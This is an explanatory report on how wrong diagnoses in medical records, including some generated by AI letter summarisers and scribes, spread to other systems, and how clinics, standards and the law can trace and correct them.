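When a duty passes from one organisation to another, each needs a named person responsible for its part. A developer may send notice of an update to an address that nobody at the clinic reads, and both sides will later claim to have done their part. The contract should say who sends the notice, who must acknowledge it, and that the update is held until they do. Duties that nobody thought to list will still arise, and the medical director should be responsible for each one until someone else accepts it.

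## How a wrong label spreads to other systems

A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a regular check for damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that he had never had diabetes, but an AI-generated entry in his medical record wrongly listed him as diabetic. The screening service seems to have acted on a label it received from his GP practice, without making a mistake of its own.

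### From tonsillitis to a diabetes appointment

Around the time the patient went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, an entry marked "generated by Annie AI" appeared in his GP record. Annie, made by the company Anima, reads the letters a practice receives. According to Anima (2024), it matches each letter to a patient, writes a summary, and suggests clinical codes and follow-up tasks for staff to approve.

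The entry listed chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from late the previous year. It also listed medicines and doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. None of these details was accurate, according to the patient and other records that Fortune reviewed. The entry even gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

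Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Fortune that a medical summariser had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Anima did not answer Fortune's questions.

At first the patient thought the letter was an administrative mistake. He happened to have a routine blood test the next day, and a nurse there questioned the diagnosis and went through his history with him. He then requested his full records and found the entry.

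| Step | What Nolan reports | What is still inference | Who could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source letter | The entry names a hospital that does not exist | That the software was reading a real letter about tonsillitis | Whoever loaded the document, if it was the wrong one |
| AI summary | The summary contains false diagnoses and medicines | Why the software produced them | Anima, through testing or a warning about the unknown hospital |
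| Staff check | Noble says the summariser saved the wrong version | Whether the screen made this slip easy | The summariser, the practice and Anima |
| Saved entry | The false diagnosis was in the patient's record | That staff also saved a diabetes code | Anyone at the practice who compared the entry with the rest of the record |
| Invitation | The patient received a screening letter | That the false entry caused it | The screening service, but only by asking the practice |

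The invented address looks like something from a sample letter. The software may have made up the whole document, which would point to a fault in Anima's model. Or someone may have given it a test document and linked that to a real patient, which would point to a mistake in handling files. Nobody has published the source letter, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

Noble's account of the staff check is plausible, but "human error" doesn't fully explain the failure. The summariser evidently had the information and competence to find the mistake, two of the conditions for a meaningful review. The practice could have protected the summariser from interruptions, and Anima could have designed the software to discard a draft once someone had started to correct it. Another NHS worker told Fortune that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

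Noble also said that AI never processes documents at the practice, because Anima only suggests codes and a summary to a human reviewer. Chiddingfold Surgery's *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026) gives patients a similar assurance about its letter system. The distinction between suggesting and processing matters only if the reviewer's corrections reach the record, because a suggestion that someone saves unchanged has the same effect as an automatic entry.

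### How a sentence becomes a code

Someone probably saved a diabetes code along with the summary, because a false sentence in the man's record alone would probably not have produced the invitation. According to *Diabetic eye screening: cohort management* (2026), official guidance for England, a practice must give a patient a diabetes code from SNOMED, a standard clinical vocabulary, before the patient appears in the data that screening services receive automatically. This is an inference, since a practice can also refer a patient manually.

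Software can count and sort codes more easily than sentences, but a code often loses the doubt in the original wording. The London entry said "likely angina", which would tell a GP that the diagnosis was uncertain. If staff had entered this as a code for angina, "likely" would have been lost. A coder or an AI system can also misread "mother has diabetes" or "test for diabetes" as a diagnosis of the patient. Other software may then act on the code without anyone checking the original sentence.

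GP practices have a financial reason to find codes. Anima advertises that its tool helps them collect as much money as they can under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a scheme that ties part of a practice's income to the care it provides. Practices can adjust how sensitive the coding is. Someone with clinical knowledge should choose this setting, as with the threshold for urgent messages.

Anima's advertisement says that Annie "can't miss anything", but the company had earlier warned in *Release notes v1.3.12* (2023) that Annie's summaries could contain false information. For example, if a patient wrote only "medicine", Annie might report that the patient wanted to discuss side effects. The warning was about summaries of patients' requests, not hospital letters, but it shows that Anima knew its software could add details nobody had supplied.

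### A register that adds names automatically and removes them by hand

The diabetes codes reach screening services through a system called GP2DRS, which extracts them from GP records each month. NHS Digital's *General Practice to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening (GP2DRS)* describes the process as "entirely reliant on correct information being recorded in GP systems". Each local screening service uploads the data and keeps its own register. It should screen a newly diagnosed patient within three months of learning about the diagnosis.

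Suppose a practice saves a wrong diabetes code on 2 March, the system extracts it on 15 March, and the practice deletes it on 20 March. The patient will not appear in April's data, but he will still be on the screening service's register. The service's checks will show him as "missing", which could equally mean he has moved away or died, so staff will have to ask the practice why.

*Diabetic eye screening: managing the screening register* (2024) told services to make at least two attempts to find out whether a patient had diabetes, and to get evidence that the practice had read the enquiry. They also had to document their evidence before changing the patient's status to "not diabetic". Until someone finishes this work, the patient may receive further invitations. Even afterwards, his name stays in the service's database, marked as off the register.

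There is a good reason to make removing patients from the register harder than adding them. *Audits can ensure patients don't slip through diabetic eye screening net* (PHE Screening, 2016) described the opposite error, in which people with diabetes missed screening because of how their practices had coded them. Someone who misses screening could lose their sight, while someone invited by mistake may be worried and perhaps waste an appointment. A service that deleted every patient who vanished from the monthly data would risk leaving people with diabetes unscreened. But keeping those patients on the register also means that a practice cannot remove a wrong label from it just by correcting its own record.

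### Insurers, other providers and copied notes

A screening service at least gets a new list every month. Other organisations may receive a label only once.

In the United States, a clinic's bill to an insurer includes diagnosis codes. Correcting the patient's record later doesn't change the code on a bill the clinic has already sent. By then, the insurer may have enrolled the patient in a diabetes programme or raised its estimate of what his care will cost.

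When the patient arrives at another hospital, staff there may look up his record and see the current version. If the hospital imports the diagnosis into its own record, as most American hospitals can, its staff must maintain that copy separately. The copy can also bring the error back. Suppose the first clinic deletes the diabetes code, and six months later the hospital sends the clinic a letter that lists diabetes among the patient's past conditions. The clinic's letter-reading software suggests the code again, this time based on a genuine hospital letter.

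Clinicians can spread an error within a single record too. A physician who sees a patient regularly may start each note by copying the last one and editing it. Each copy has a new date and signature. If "type 2 diabetes" appears in five notes by three physicians, a reader may think all three confirmed the diagnosis, when two of them only left it in the copied text.

### Risk scores, AI summaries and trained models

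Software can also use a wrong label to calculate something new. Suppose a hospital gives patients two points for diabetes, two for heart disease and one for a recent hospital stay, and a nurse phones everyone with at least four points. The London patient should have scored one point, for his hospital stay with tonsillitis. The two false diagnoses would raise his score to five, so the nurse would call him, and someone who needed the call might have to wait. Correcting the record would lower the score the next time the software calculated it, but would not change a score that someone had already copied into a letter or spreadsheet.

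A wrong label can also spread through AI systems that write new notes from old ones. According to Anima's *Scribe*, the company's tool for recording consultations uses relevant parts of the existing record to draft notes and codes, which staff then review. If the record wrongly lists diabetes, a new draft could repeat the error even though nobody mentioned diabetes in the consultation. The reviewer might then see the diagnosis in both the draft and the record and conclude that the draft was right.

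LLMs may elaborate on an error as well as repeat it. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers put a made-up medical detail into questions for chatbots. The chatbots routinely elaborated on it, explaining conditions and treatments that do not exist. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate significantly reduced these errors. The experiment did not test summaries of patients' records, where a false diagnosis is harder to suspect because the condition is real, but a developer could easily add such a warning and test whether it helps.

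Developers may also train models on records that contain the error. One false diagnosis among a million records will have almost no effect, but a model can learn a repeated mistake as a pattern. If the developer tests the model against records with the same mistake, the model will seem accurate when it repeats it.

Training data can be difficult to correct because developers often remove patients' identities to protect their privacy. In 2020, the company Abridge said it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of transcribed medical conversations without identifying details (Sisson, *Does AI belong in the exam room?*). If a patient later reported an error in one of those conversations, the company might have no way to find the transcript.

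| Where the label goes | Does a later correction reach it? |
|---|---|
| Eye screening register | Indirectly: the patient disappears from the monthly data and staff must ask why |
| Insurer | Only if the clinic sends a corrected bill |
| Hospital that looks up the record | Yes, at the next lookup |
| Hospital that has imported the diagnosis | Only if it receives an update and applies it |
| Copied note | No, someone must correct each note |
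| Risk score | When the software recalculates it |
| AI summary | New summaries can reflect it, but saved ones keep the error |
| Trained model | Not unless the developer retrains it on corrected data |

The first row follows the English screening guidance. The other rows describe how such systems typically work, and a particular product may do better. A hospital should therefore ask its suppliers what happens to each copy when someone corrects the original.

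### Copied and derived labels

A downstream copy is a label, or something derived from it, in a system other than the one where someone first recorded the label. A copied label has the same content as the original, such as "type 2 diabetes" in an insurer's file. A derived label is a new item that a person or a program produced because of the original, such as an invitation to eye screening, a risk score of five or a refusal of insurance cover.

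Copied labels are easier to find than scores calculated from them. A hospital that searches its systems for a patient's diabetes code should find most of the copies. The search will miss a risk score calculated from the code, because the score is a number that doesn't contain the code. To find the score, the hospital has to know which calculations used the code.

A label derived from a wrong one can also remain after every copy of the original is gone. Suppose an insurer refuses a man life insurance because his record wrongly says he has diabetes and heart disease. His practice and the insurer then delete both diagnoses, but the refusal stands unless someone reconsiders the application. When he applies to another company, its form may ask whether any insurer has ever turned him down. The truthful answer is yes, so the error can affect a decision by a company that never received either diagnosis.

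A label derived from an error can look like evidence for that error. A locum doctor covering for an absent colleague might open the London patient's record and find a diagnosis of diabetes, a list of medicines and an invitation to diabetic eye screening. These would seem to confirm each other, yet the first two came from the same false summary and the third probably did too. Software that reads only the record cannot check with the patient, as the nurse who questioned the diagnosis could, and it may rate diabetes as more likely with each new item.

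Anyone who finds a wrong label therefore needs to ask where it went and what people and programs did because of it. In the London case, that would include checking whether anyone prescribed or refused a medicine because of the false entry.

### How common the errors are and how long they last

Medical records contained errors long before AI. Atiku and Olakotan cite 2020 research by Bell and colleagues, which found that patients routinely identify clinically serious mistakes in their outpatient visit notes, and a 2021 study by Lam and colleagues, which found that barriers still keep many patients from speaking up. Patients therefore probably report only some of the errors they notice, and those who never read their notes can't notice any.

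AI has added new kinds of error. Stanciuc (2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found AI scribes recording wrong drug names and diagnoses in NHS records. Twenty-seven AI scribes were in use, and according to Stanciuc none is regulated as a medical device. That seems to contradict a statement by Anima (2025) that its scribe was registered as a Class 1 device, the low-risk category, unless Stanciuc means stricter regulation than this.

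The Reddit comments that Atiku and Olakotan collected give a better idea of what the errors look like, though nobody has verified them. In one case, a patient with an accent had been in hospital with disseminated zoster, a widespread form of shingles, but the AI wrote at length about HIV and how it might have been transmitted, and nobody corrected it. In another, the scribe listed every possible manifestation of a child's metabolic disease as a separate problem with its own plan. If staff had turned that list into codes, many diagnoses would have been added to the child's record from one visit.

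Another commenter described a therapist who found out late that her scribe had often confused who said what. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates why errors can last. The therapist had no reason to reread old notes until she suspected a problem, and anyone who read them before then would have assumed they were accurate.

It is hard to estimate an error rate from such cases. The London error came to light only because it produced a strange invitation and a nurse asked about it, though Noble may be right that it was a one-off at that practice. If the summary had invented a condition with no screening programme, such as mild asthma, the patient might never have found out. The NHS worker told Fortune that many older or less literate patients may not realise anything is wrong.

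Even a low error rate could affect many people. Anima's *See What Your Practice Is Missing in 60 Seconds* claims that practices saved more than a million clinical documents to patients' records in January 2026. At a hypothetical rate of one false diagnosis per 10,000 documents, about 100 patients would be affected that month. Anima points out that tired staff also make mistakes when they code letters by hand. To compare the two fairly, researchers would take a random sample of letters, have clinicians decide on the correct codes, and count the errors that remain in the record after staff review, with and without the software.

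### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

A label can also misstate what happened at a visit. In a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, a patient alleges that his notes recorded consent he never gave (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Sharp says it cannot comment on pending litigation.

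According to the complaint, Sharp began using Abridge's AI scribe in April 2025. Jose Saucedo had an appointment that July and says he learned it had been recorded only when he read his visit notes. The notes allegedly included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. California law prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

Reports differ on who wrote the disputed statement. de Marco says the lawsuit blames Abridge's software for inserting it automatically, while HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* says the lawsuit accuses the clinic of marking down consent without asking. If the software added the sentence to every note by default, whoever set that default could have prevented the error, but if staff entered it, the clinic could have. Either way, a clinician who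 had been in the room would have known whether anyone asked the patient, and could have checked the sentence.

Abridge's guidance may help its defence. Sisson reports that the company tells clinicians to follow their organisation's rules on consent and suggests a question they could ask. But advice to ask for consent would be a weak safeguard if the software also recorded consent when nobody had asked.

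According to an estimate in the lawsuit, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Some may have agreed, so the consent sentence is not necessarily false in all their notes. If the sentence was added automatically, it would look identical whether or not the patient had agreed. Sharp could not correct the records by deleting it everywhere, because that would also remove evidence of genuine consent. Someone would have to find out what happened at each visit, months or years later.

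A manager who relied on a false record of consent might also allow a supplier to keep a recording, or reject a patient's complaint because the notes said he had agreed. According to Saucedo's lawsuit, the clinic apologised to him and told him that the recording could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. He is seeking damages and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, wants his medical records amended. Amending them would not by itself delete the recording.

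## Correcting a wrong label in every system that holds it

After a clinic deletes a false diagnosis from its own record, other organisations may still hold copies, and some may already have acted on them. The clinic therefore needs a correction path, a fixed sequence in which staff report a suspected error, decide whether the label is false, correct it at its source and then correct every downstream copy.

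Suppose the invented clinic uses software that reads incoming letters and suggests diagnosis codes. A hospital letter about a patient, Mr Lane, mentions that his mother has type 2 diabetes. The software suggests the code for type 2 diabetes, and a records clerk accepts it. Within a month five organisations hold the diagnosis: the clinic, the hospital, his insurer, his pharmacy and a diabetes education programme. Mr Lane finds out when the programme phones to invite him to a class.

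### The steps and their owners

| Step | What happens | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | Someone says the label looks wrong, and staff open a case | Records manager |
| 2. Flag | Staff mark the label as disputed | Records staff |
| 3. Decide | Someone examines the evidence and decides whether the label is false | A clinician qualified to make the diagnosis |
| 4. Correct the source | Staff amend the entry and keep the old version | Records staff |
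| 5. List recipients | Staff find out which systems received the label | Records staff, with the technical team |
| 6. Notify | Staff send each recipient the correction | Records staff |
| 7. Confirm | Each recipient reports that it has changed its copy | A named contact at each recipient |
| 8. Reverse | Staff undo what people and programs did because of the label | Operational staff for queues and invitations, a prescriber for medicines |
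| 9. Repair | Someone fixes the cause, so the software does not write the label again | The supplier for a software fault, the clinic for its own settings |

With so many owners a case could easily stall, so the records manager should keep it open until all of them have reported back.

Mr Lane should be able to report the error to whoever he is already talking to. The caller from the diabetes programme has never seen his record and can't correct it, but she can pass the report to the clinic.

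The temporary flag should leave the label in place, because the label may be true, and add a warning such as "Disputed by patient on 1 June, check before relying on this". If staff hid a genuine diabetes diagnosis while they investigated, a surgical team might not monitor the patient's blood sugar. Staff should also pause anything that would be dangerous if the label were false, such as a new drug that lowers blood sugar. An eye test can go ahead, because an unnecessary one does little harm. If Mr Lane is due to have an operation tomorrow, the clinic should phone the hospital today without waiting for a decision on the label.

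The clinician then has to decide whether Mr Lane has diabetes and whether anyone ever had good reason to think so. A blood test helps with the first question and the hospital letter with the second. For other labels, someone else may make the decision. A billing supervisor can correct a wrong fee category. A disputed statement of consent, like the one in the Sharp lawsuit, needs evidence from someone who was in the room.

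To reverse the consequences of a wrong label, staff have to find the labels derived from it as well as its copies. A prescriber checks whether anyone started or withheld a medicine because of the diagnosis, the programme takes Mr Lane off its calling list, and the insurer recalculates any score that used the diagnosis. Some consequences are permanent, such as a morning lost to an unnecessary appointment. The clinic should send Mr Lane a letter saying that he never had diabetes and that the entry was a mistake. He can show the letter to any organisation that holds the label without the clinic knowing.

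To get the software fixed, the clinic sends the supplier the hospital letter, the software's output and the version number. The supplier should reproduce the error, fix it and run the letter through the software again. The clinic also has to look for other affected patients, because software that confused Mr Lane with his mother has probably made the same mistake before. The software should warn staff when it suggests a code that a clinician has already rejected for that patient, but it should not block the code permanently, since Mr Lane could develop diabetes later.

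### Why deleting the entry can make things worse

Deleting a wrong diagnosis from one system may not remove it from the others. If the clinic deletes diabetes from Mr Lane's record, a hospital that later asks for his diagnoses will receive a list without diabetes. The hospital can't tell whether the clinic withdrew the diagnosis or left it out, so it may keep its own copy.

Deleting the label also removes the explanation for whatever followed. A physician who sees that Mr Lane took a diabetes drug for two weeks could not tell why. The letter-reading software would have no record that anyone had considered and rejected diabetes. If the error had harmed him, an investigator would have lost the main evidence.

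Under EVMS's *Amendment or change to health record patient request*, a US medical group's procedure, medical records staff correct a paper record by drawing a single line through the error and writing the correction beside it, so that both stay legible. In the group's electronic record, a correction changes the entry's status from "finalized" to "amended, unsigned" and creates a task for someone to sign it.

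A hurried reader who sees the old entry may notice "type 2 diabetes" and miss the note that it was wrong, and an AI system that summarises the record may do the same. The old entry should therefore stay in the record's history but not appear in the current list of diagnoses or in the text that AI tools read.

Some errors need stricter treatment. If the original note in which an AI scribe combined the married couple's illnesses stayed visible in the wife's record, anyone who opened it would learn about her husband's bleeding. The clinic should move that information to his record and restrict the old version to the few people who may need it for an investigation.

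### What a corrected record looks like

FHIR, the data standard for exchanging health records, supports most of these steps. This is a simplified version of Mr Lane's record.

| Date | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Diagnosis, version 1 | Type 2 diabetes, "confirmed" |
| 4 May | Provenance | Letter software 3.2 suggested the code from hospital letter 71, and a records clerk accepted it |
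| 6 May | Message log | The clinic sent the diagnosis to the hospital, insurer, pharmacy and diabetes programme |
| 1 June | Diagnosis, version 2 | Type 2 diabetes, "unconfirmed" |
| 3 June | Diagnosis, version 3 | Type 2 diabetes, "entered-in-error" |
| 3 June | Provenance | Dr Patel rejected the diagnosis: letter 71 refers to the patient's mother, and his blood sugar is normal |
| 3 June | Summary of letter 71, version 2 | Replaces version 1, which stays on file as "superseded" |
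| 3 June | Message log | The clinic sent the correction to all four recipients |
| 5 June | Message log | The hospital, pharmacy and programme confirmed the change, but the insurer has not replied |

Provenance is the record of where an entry came from, who or what produced it, and when. The first provenance entry lets Dr Patel go straight to the letter. Without it, she would see only a confirmed diagnosis and might assume that a colleague had made it.

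The verification status of a diagnosis indicates to other systems how reliable it is. FHIR distinguishes a "refuted" diagnosis, which later evidence has ruled out, from one "entered-in-error", which should never have been in the record. Mr Lane's diabetes diagnosis came from a misread sentence, so its status should be "entered-in-error". "Refuted" would be right if a physician had reasonably suspected diabetes and a test had then excluded it.

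The clinic also made an avoidable mistake on 4 May, when it stored the software's suggestion as "confirmed" although no clinician had seen it. If the clinic had marked the suggestion "unconfirmed" until a clinician agreed, the four recipients would have received the diagnosis with that label.

These features help only if both systems use them. A hospital may import the diagnosis and drop its provenance.

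HL7 International, which develops FHIR, has a trial standard for patients' requests to correct their records, the *Patient Request for Corrections Implementation Guide*. In one of the guide's examples, a man's record wrongly lists him as a smoker. His app sends a message to the clinic's system, which opens a task that he can follow until the clinic accepts or refuses the correction. If the clinic refuses, he can record his disagreement.

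The guide standardises only communication about the request, and a person still has to evaluate the request and change the record. The guide also assumes that insurers and health information exchanges will usually handle a request only if the error began with them. Mr Lane could therefore use it to track his request to the clinic, but it would not tell him whether his insurer had corrected its copy.

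### Why each system has to confirm

Suppose each of the five organisations has a 90% chance of correcting its copy, independently of the others. The chance that all five copies are corrected is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Out of 100 patients like Mr Lane, about 41 would still have a wrong diagnosis in at least one organisation's records.

Assuming that failures are independent affects the number but not the conclusion. If one faulty address list caused every failure, each patient's five corrections would all succeed or all fail, and 90 patients in 100 would have five correct copies. If no patient ever had more than one failure, only 50 would. Depending on how the failures overlap, between 10 and 50 patients in 100 would still have a wrong copy.

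Confirmation lets the clinic try again where a correction failed. If a second attempt also works 90% of the time, each copy has a 99% chance of being corrected, and the chance that all five are correct rises to about 95%. Without confirmation, the clinic would have to resend every correction to everyone or assume that the first attempt had worked. Even if only one copy is missed, the organisation that holds it can send the wrong diagnosis back to the others.

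The insurer should confirm that it has changed the diagnosis and list everyone it sent the old one to. An automatic receipt shows only that the insurer's computer received the correction, which may still be waiting in a queue that nobody reads. For a dangerous label, such as a wrong blood group, the clinic should ask the recipient to read out what its system now shows.

### The right to amendment in the United States

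American patients have a right to request corrections under a federal privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.526, which the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out in full. The rule covers most healthcare providers and health insurers. It applies to the "designated record set", roughly the medical, billing and other records that an organisation uses to make decisions about patients. The organisation may refuse a request on four grounds:

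- it did not create the information, unless the patient has reason to believe that whoever did is no longer available to amend it;
- the information is not part of the designated record set;
- the patient would have no right to inspect the information;
- the information is accurate and complete.

The organisation has 60 days to act and may take up to 30 more if it explains the delay in writing. If it accepts the request, it must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names and anyone else who it knows has the information and who might rely on it to the patient's detriment. A provider or insurer that receives such a notice from another must amend its own records.

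If an organisation denies a patient's request for a correction, the patient may submit a statement of disagreement, which the organisation must include whenever it discloses the disputed information. Some standard electronic transactions have no room for the statement, in which case the organisation may send it separately. An insurer could therefore receive a diagnosis code in one message and the patient's objection in another.

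The rule works fairly well for Mr Lane at the clinic, which created the code and has no good ground for refusing to amend it. The hospital could refuse if he went there first, because the diagnosis came from the clinic. That refusal would be reasonable, since the clinic can check the letter, but he would then have to find out where the error began.

The rule has several gaps. The duty to inform others applies only when an organisation accepts a patient's request, so it does not cover an error that a nurse finds before the patient does. The organisation must inform only the recipients that the patient names or that it knows about, so one with poor logs may have fewer to inform. The rule does not require recipients to confirm that they have made the change. Because an organisation can comply by adding a link to the amendment, the false code could stay in the active list, where software may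 read it and ignore the link.

Mr Lane can't easily fill these gaps himself. Under 45 CFR 164.528, he may ask for a list of those who received his information in the past six years. But the list can leave out disclosures for treatment, payment and healthcare operations, and the clinic probably sent the diagnosis to all four organisations for one of those purposes. A life insurer would be outside the amendment rule, which covers health plans but not life insurance.

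### Rectification under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it have the same Articles 16 and 19. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed. An organisation normally has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. Article 18 lets a patient who disputes the accuracy of data have its use restricted while the organisation checks it, which gives the temporary flag some legal support.

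Article 19 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* requires more notification than the American rule. An organisation that rectifies data must tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, "unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". It must also tell the patient who those recipients are if the patient asks. In Britain, Mr Lane could therefore get the list of recipients, which the American rule does not guarantee.

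But an organisation with no log of its disclosures may find it impossible or very laborious to tell every recipient. The exception makes sense for a letter copied 20 years ago, but less so for a system that a clinic bought last year, because the clinic could have asked for a log. Article 19 also does not require recipients to confirm that they have made a correction, or the organisation that made the error to check, although recipients have their own duty to keep personal data accurate.

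According to NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records*, a patient who is unhappy with the result can complain to the organisation and then to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, or consider legal action.

### Labels that record an opinion or a score

Both systems of law are harder to use when an organisation says that a wrong label is accurate. In *Your right to get your data corrected*, the ICO gives the example of a doctor who records an illness and later finds that the patient does not have it. The record should probably keep both the first diagnosis and the final finding, because together they accurately describe the patient's care. It would be difficult to call the record inaccurate if it makes the final finding clear.

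Medical Protection's advice *When a patient wants to amend their medical records* adds that an initial diagnosis may help whoever treats the patient later. *Rectification Of Inaccuracies Within Medical Records*, a note by the law firm Nelsons, describes a case in which a judge said that the ICO can require the correction of factual errors, such as a wrong date of birth, but cannot make a doctor amend a medical opinion.

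This approach is sensible for a diagnosis that a doctor made. It is much weaker for one that software produced and a clerk accepted, because no doctor held the opinion that the record is meant to preserve. A physician's signature makes the entry a record of the physician's opinion only if the physician read the letter and agreed with the software. If the physician signed 40 summaries without reading them, the entry records only what the software wrote. Provenance data can help distinguish these cases, for instance by showing whether the physician opened the letter.

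Suppose the hospital also used Mr Lane's false diagnosis to calculate a risk score of five, when the correct score was three. Staff use the score to judge Mr Lane's health, so the hospital would have a poor defence if it called the score accurate because the formula does produce five from the data it had. But neither the American rule nor Articles 16 and 19 expressly require an organisation to recalculate everything it derived from a corrected entry. The duty to notify may also not cover someone who received the score but never the diagnosis. A patient should therefore ask for the correction of the diagnosis "and anything calculated from it".

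### How patients' requests fare

Few patients use their right to amendment. Hanauer, Preib and colleagues (2014), in *Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests*, examined every request in the files of the University of Michigan Health System from March 2006 to December 2012. Only 181 patients made one, while the system saw about 1.1 million patients. They submitted 205 forms asking for 818 changes, and clinicians approved 49.6% of them.

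Many of the errors were the kind that matter when software reads a record. One woman's notes said she had "fibrocystic breast cancer" when she had fibrocystic breast disease, which is benign. Clinicians approved 35 of 36 requests about information that patients had seen in the portal or a printed visit summary. Those sources included items such as medications, allergies and diagnoses, but not doctors' notes. This suggests that short factual labels are easier to correct than narrative, although 36 requests are too few to be sure.

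Clinicians wrote a personal explanation for 51 of the refusals. Seven of these explanations relied on earlier records, including one in which the clinician replied that the sentence came word for word from another doctor's admission note. Two clinicians could not verify the claim because a colleague had left, and another did not remember a case from five years before. An AI-written entry may have no author who could remember the case. In one Michigan case, a clinician who had first refused a change eventually agreed to it so that the patient would stop sending emails. A clinic should therefore decide correction requests on the evidence, and ask a clinician who did not approve the original entry to hear any appeal.

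Errors may be common even though requests are few. *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access* cites a US study of 22,000 patients who read their notes, in which one in five reported an error and 40% of those considered it serious. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42% of the 6,277 respondents who had found an error or omission did nothing about it.

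Letting patients comment on their records does not help correct errors if nobody has to read the comments. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026) examines a Swedish portal that let patients attach comments to their notes and, in the Uppsala region, show them to staff. Of 1,655 comments from 2015 to 2021, 590 (35.7%) concerned errors, omissions or disagreements, such as a note that named the wrong foot. But lawyers had classified the comments in a way that left staff with no duty to read them, and the function was removed from the portal at the end of 2021.

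More than half of the comments were unrelated to the content of the notes. Some were descriptions of new symptoms or requests for medicines. A clinic that accepts such comments therefore needs someone to sort them, as it does for portal messages.

Clinics can also ask patients to check specific labels. For The Record, a trade magazine, reported in 2014 on a pilot at Geisinger Health System in which patients received their medication list before a visit and could suggest corrections on a form. Of those who returned the form, 89% asked for changes, and pharmacists accepted 67% of the changes. Patients who saw a mistake were probably more likely to return the form, so the figures don't give an error rate for all lists. But they suggest that asking patients directly finds errors that giving them a right to complain does not. The invented clinic could send Mr Lane a message whenever software adds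 a diagnosis: "We have added type 2 diabetes to your record. Is this right?"

### Finding the errors that AI caused

A hospital cannot learn how often its software makes the same mistake by correcting one patient's record. In January 2026, the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that the department's national health system for veterans had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The health system therefore could not detect patterns of error and use them to make its tools safer.

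According to the VA Office of Inspector General's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), staff could use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. The inspectors examined 135 prompts for these tools that staff had shared with each other. Seventy-nine were clinical, mostly for writing notes or summarising care. Staff could copy the results into a patient's record, where nothing identified them as AI-written.

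The inspectors then searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. But AI had very likely caused some errors. The inspectors cite a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

A better explanation is that the reporting form had no category for AI. The VA's lead on AI and patient safety told the inspectors that staff may classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never mention the AI tool. For example, if an AI summary included a fabricated diabetes diagnosis and a physician prescribed a diabetes drug because of it, the report might describe only a medication error. The official called the problem "very tricky" and said, "We don't have the best answer yet."

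The VA now plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and to train staff to recognise such events. It accepted the inspectors' three recommendations, the first "in principle", and aims to carry them out by April 2027. The category will help only if the person filing the report knows that AI wrote the entry, so the record also needs an AI tag. AHRQ gives hospitals similar advice on reporting, and suggests that they also define what counts as an AI safety event and give frontline staff a way to flag doubtful outputs.

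A tag also helps the clinic find earlier errors of the same kind. Once the clinic knows that version 3.2 of its letter software confuses patients with their relatives, it can list every diagnosis that version suggested and check those from letters that mention a mother, father or sibling. Without the tag, it would have to reread every letter or wait for more patients to complain.

England has two mandatory safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software. Each organisation must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards and the measures that control them. For letter-reading software, both logs should include the hazards that the software records a relative's illness as the patient's and that a correction does not reach other systems. The manufacturer could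 control the first hazard with better testing, and the GP practice could control it by having a clinician approve each new diagnosis.

After a case like Mr Lane's, both safety officers should reopen their logs and ask why those measures failed. This makes someone on each side responsible for step 9 of the correction path. The standards are for managing risks to patients in general, however, so someone still has to find and correct each copy of his diagnosis.

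### How much tracing is worth paying for

A clinic that followed every step for every wrong label would spend a lot of time on trivial ones. Suppose it corrects 2,000 labels a year, each label has reached five systems, and confirming the correction in each system takes ten minutes. Confirming them all would take about 1,700 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. If only one label in ten could affect a patient's care, confirming just those would take about 170 hours.

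Leaders at the VA made a similar argument about bureaucracy. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The federal memorandum behind that guidance calls for removing unnecessary requirements, but also for safeguards in proportion to the risk. The VA applied such safeguards to its AI scribe but not to its chat tools, although staff used both to write notes. Leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

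A clinic can reduce the work involved without losing the ability to trace a label. Software can automatically record the source and recipients of every label, but it must do so from the start because the clinic can't reconstruct those records later. Staff can then concentrate on getting confirmations for the labels that matter most.

- If a wrong label could change treatment, insurance cover or the urgency of care, staff should get confirmation from every recipient and check what each did because of it.
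- If it could only cause inconvenience, such as an appointment at the wrong branch, staff can correct the source, send an automatic notice and check a sample of recipients.
- If nobody outside the clinic received it, correcting the source and any internal copies is enough.

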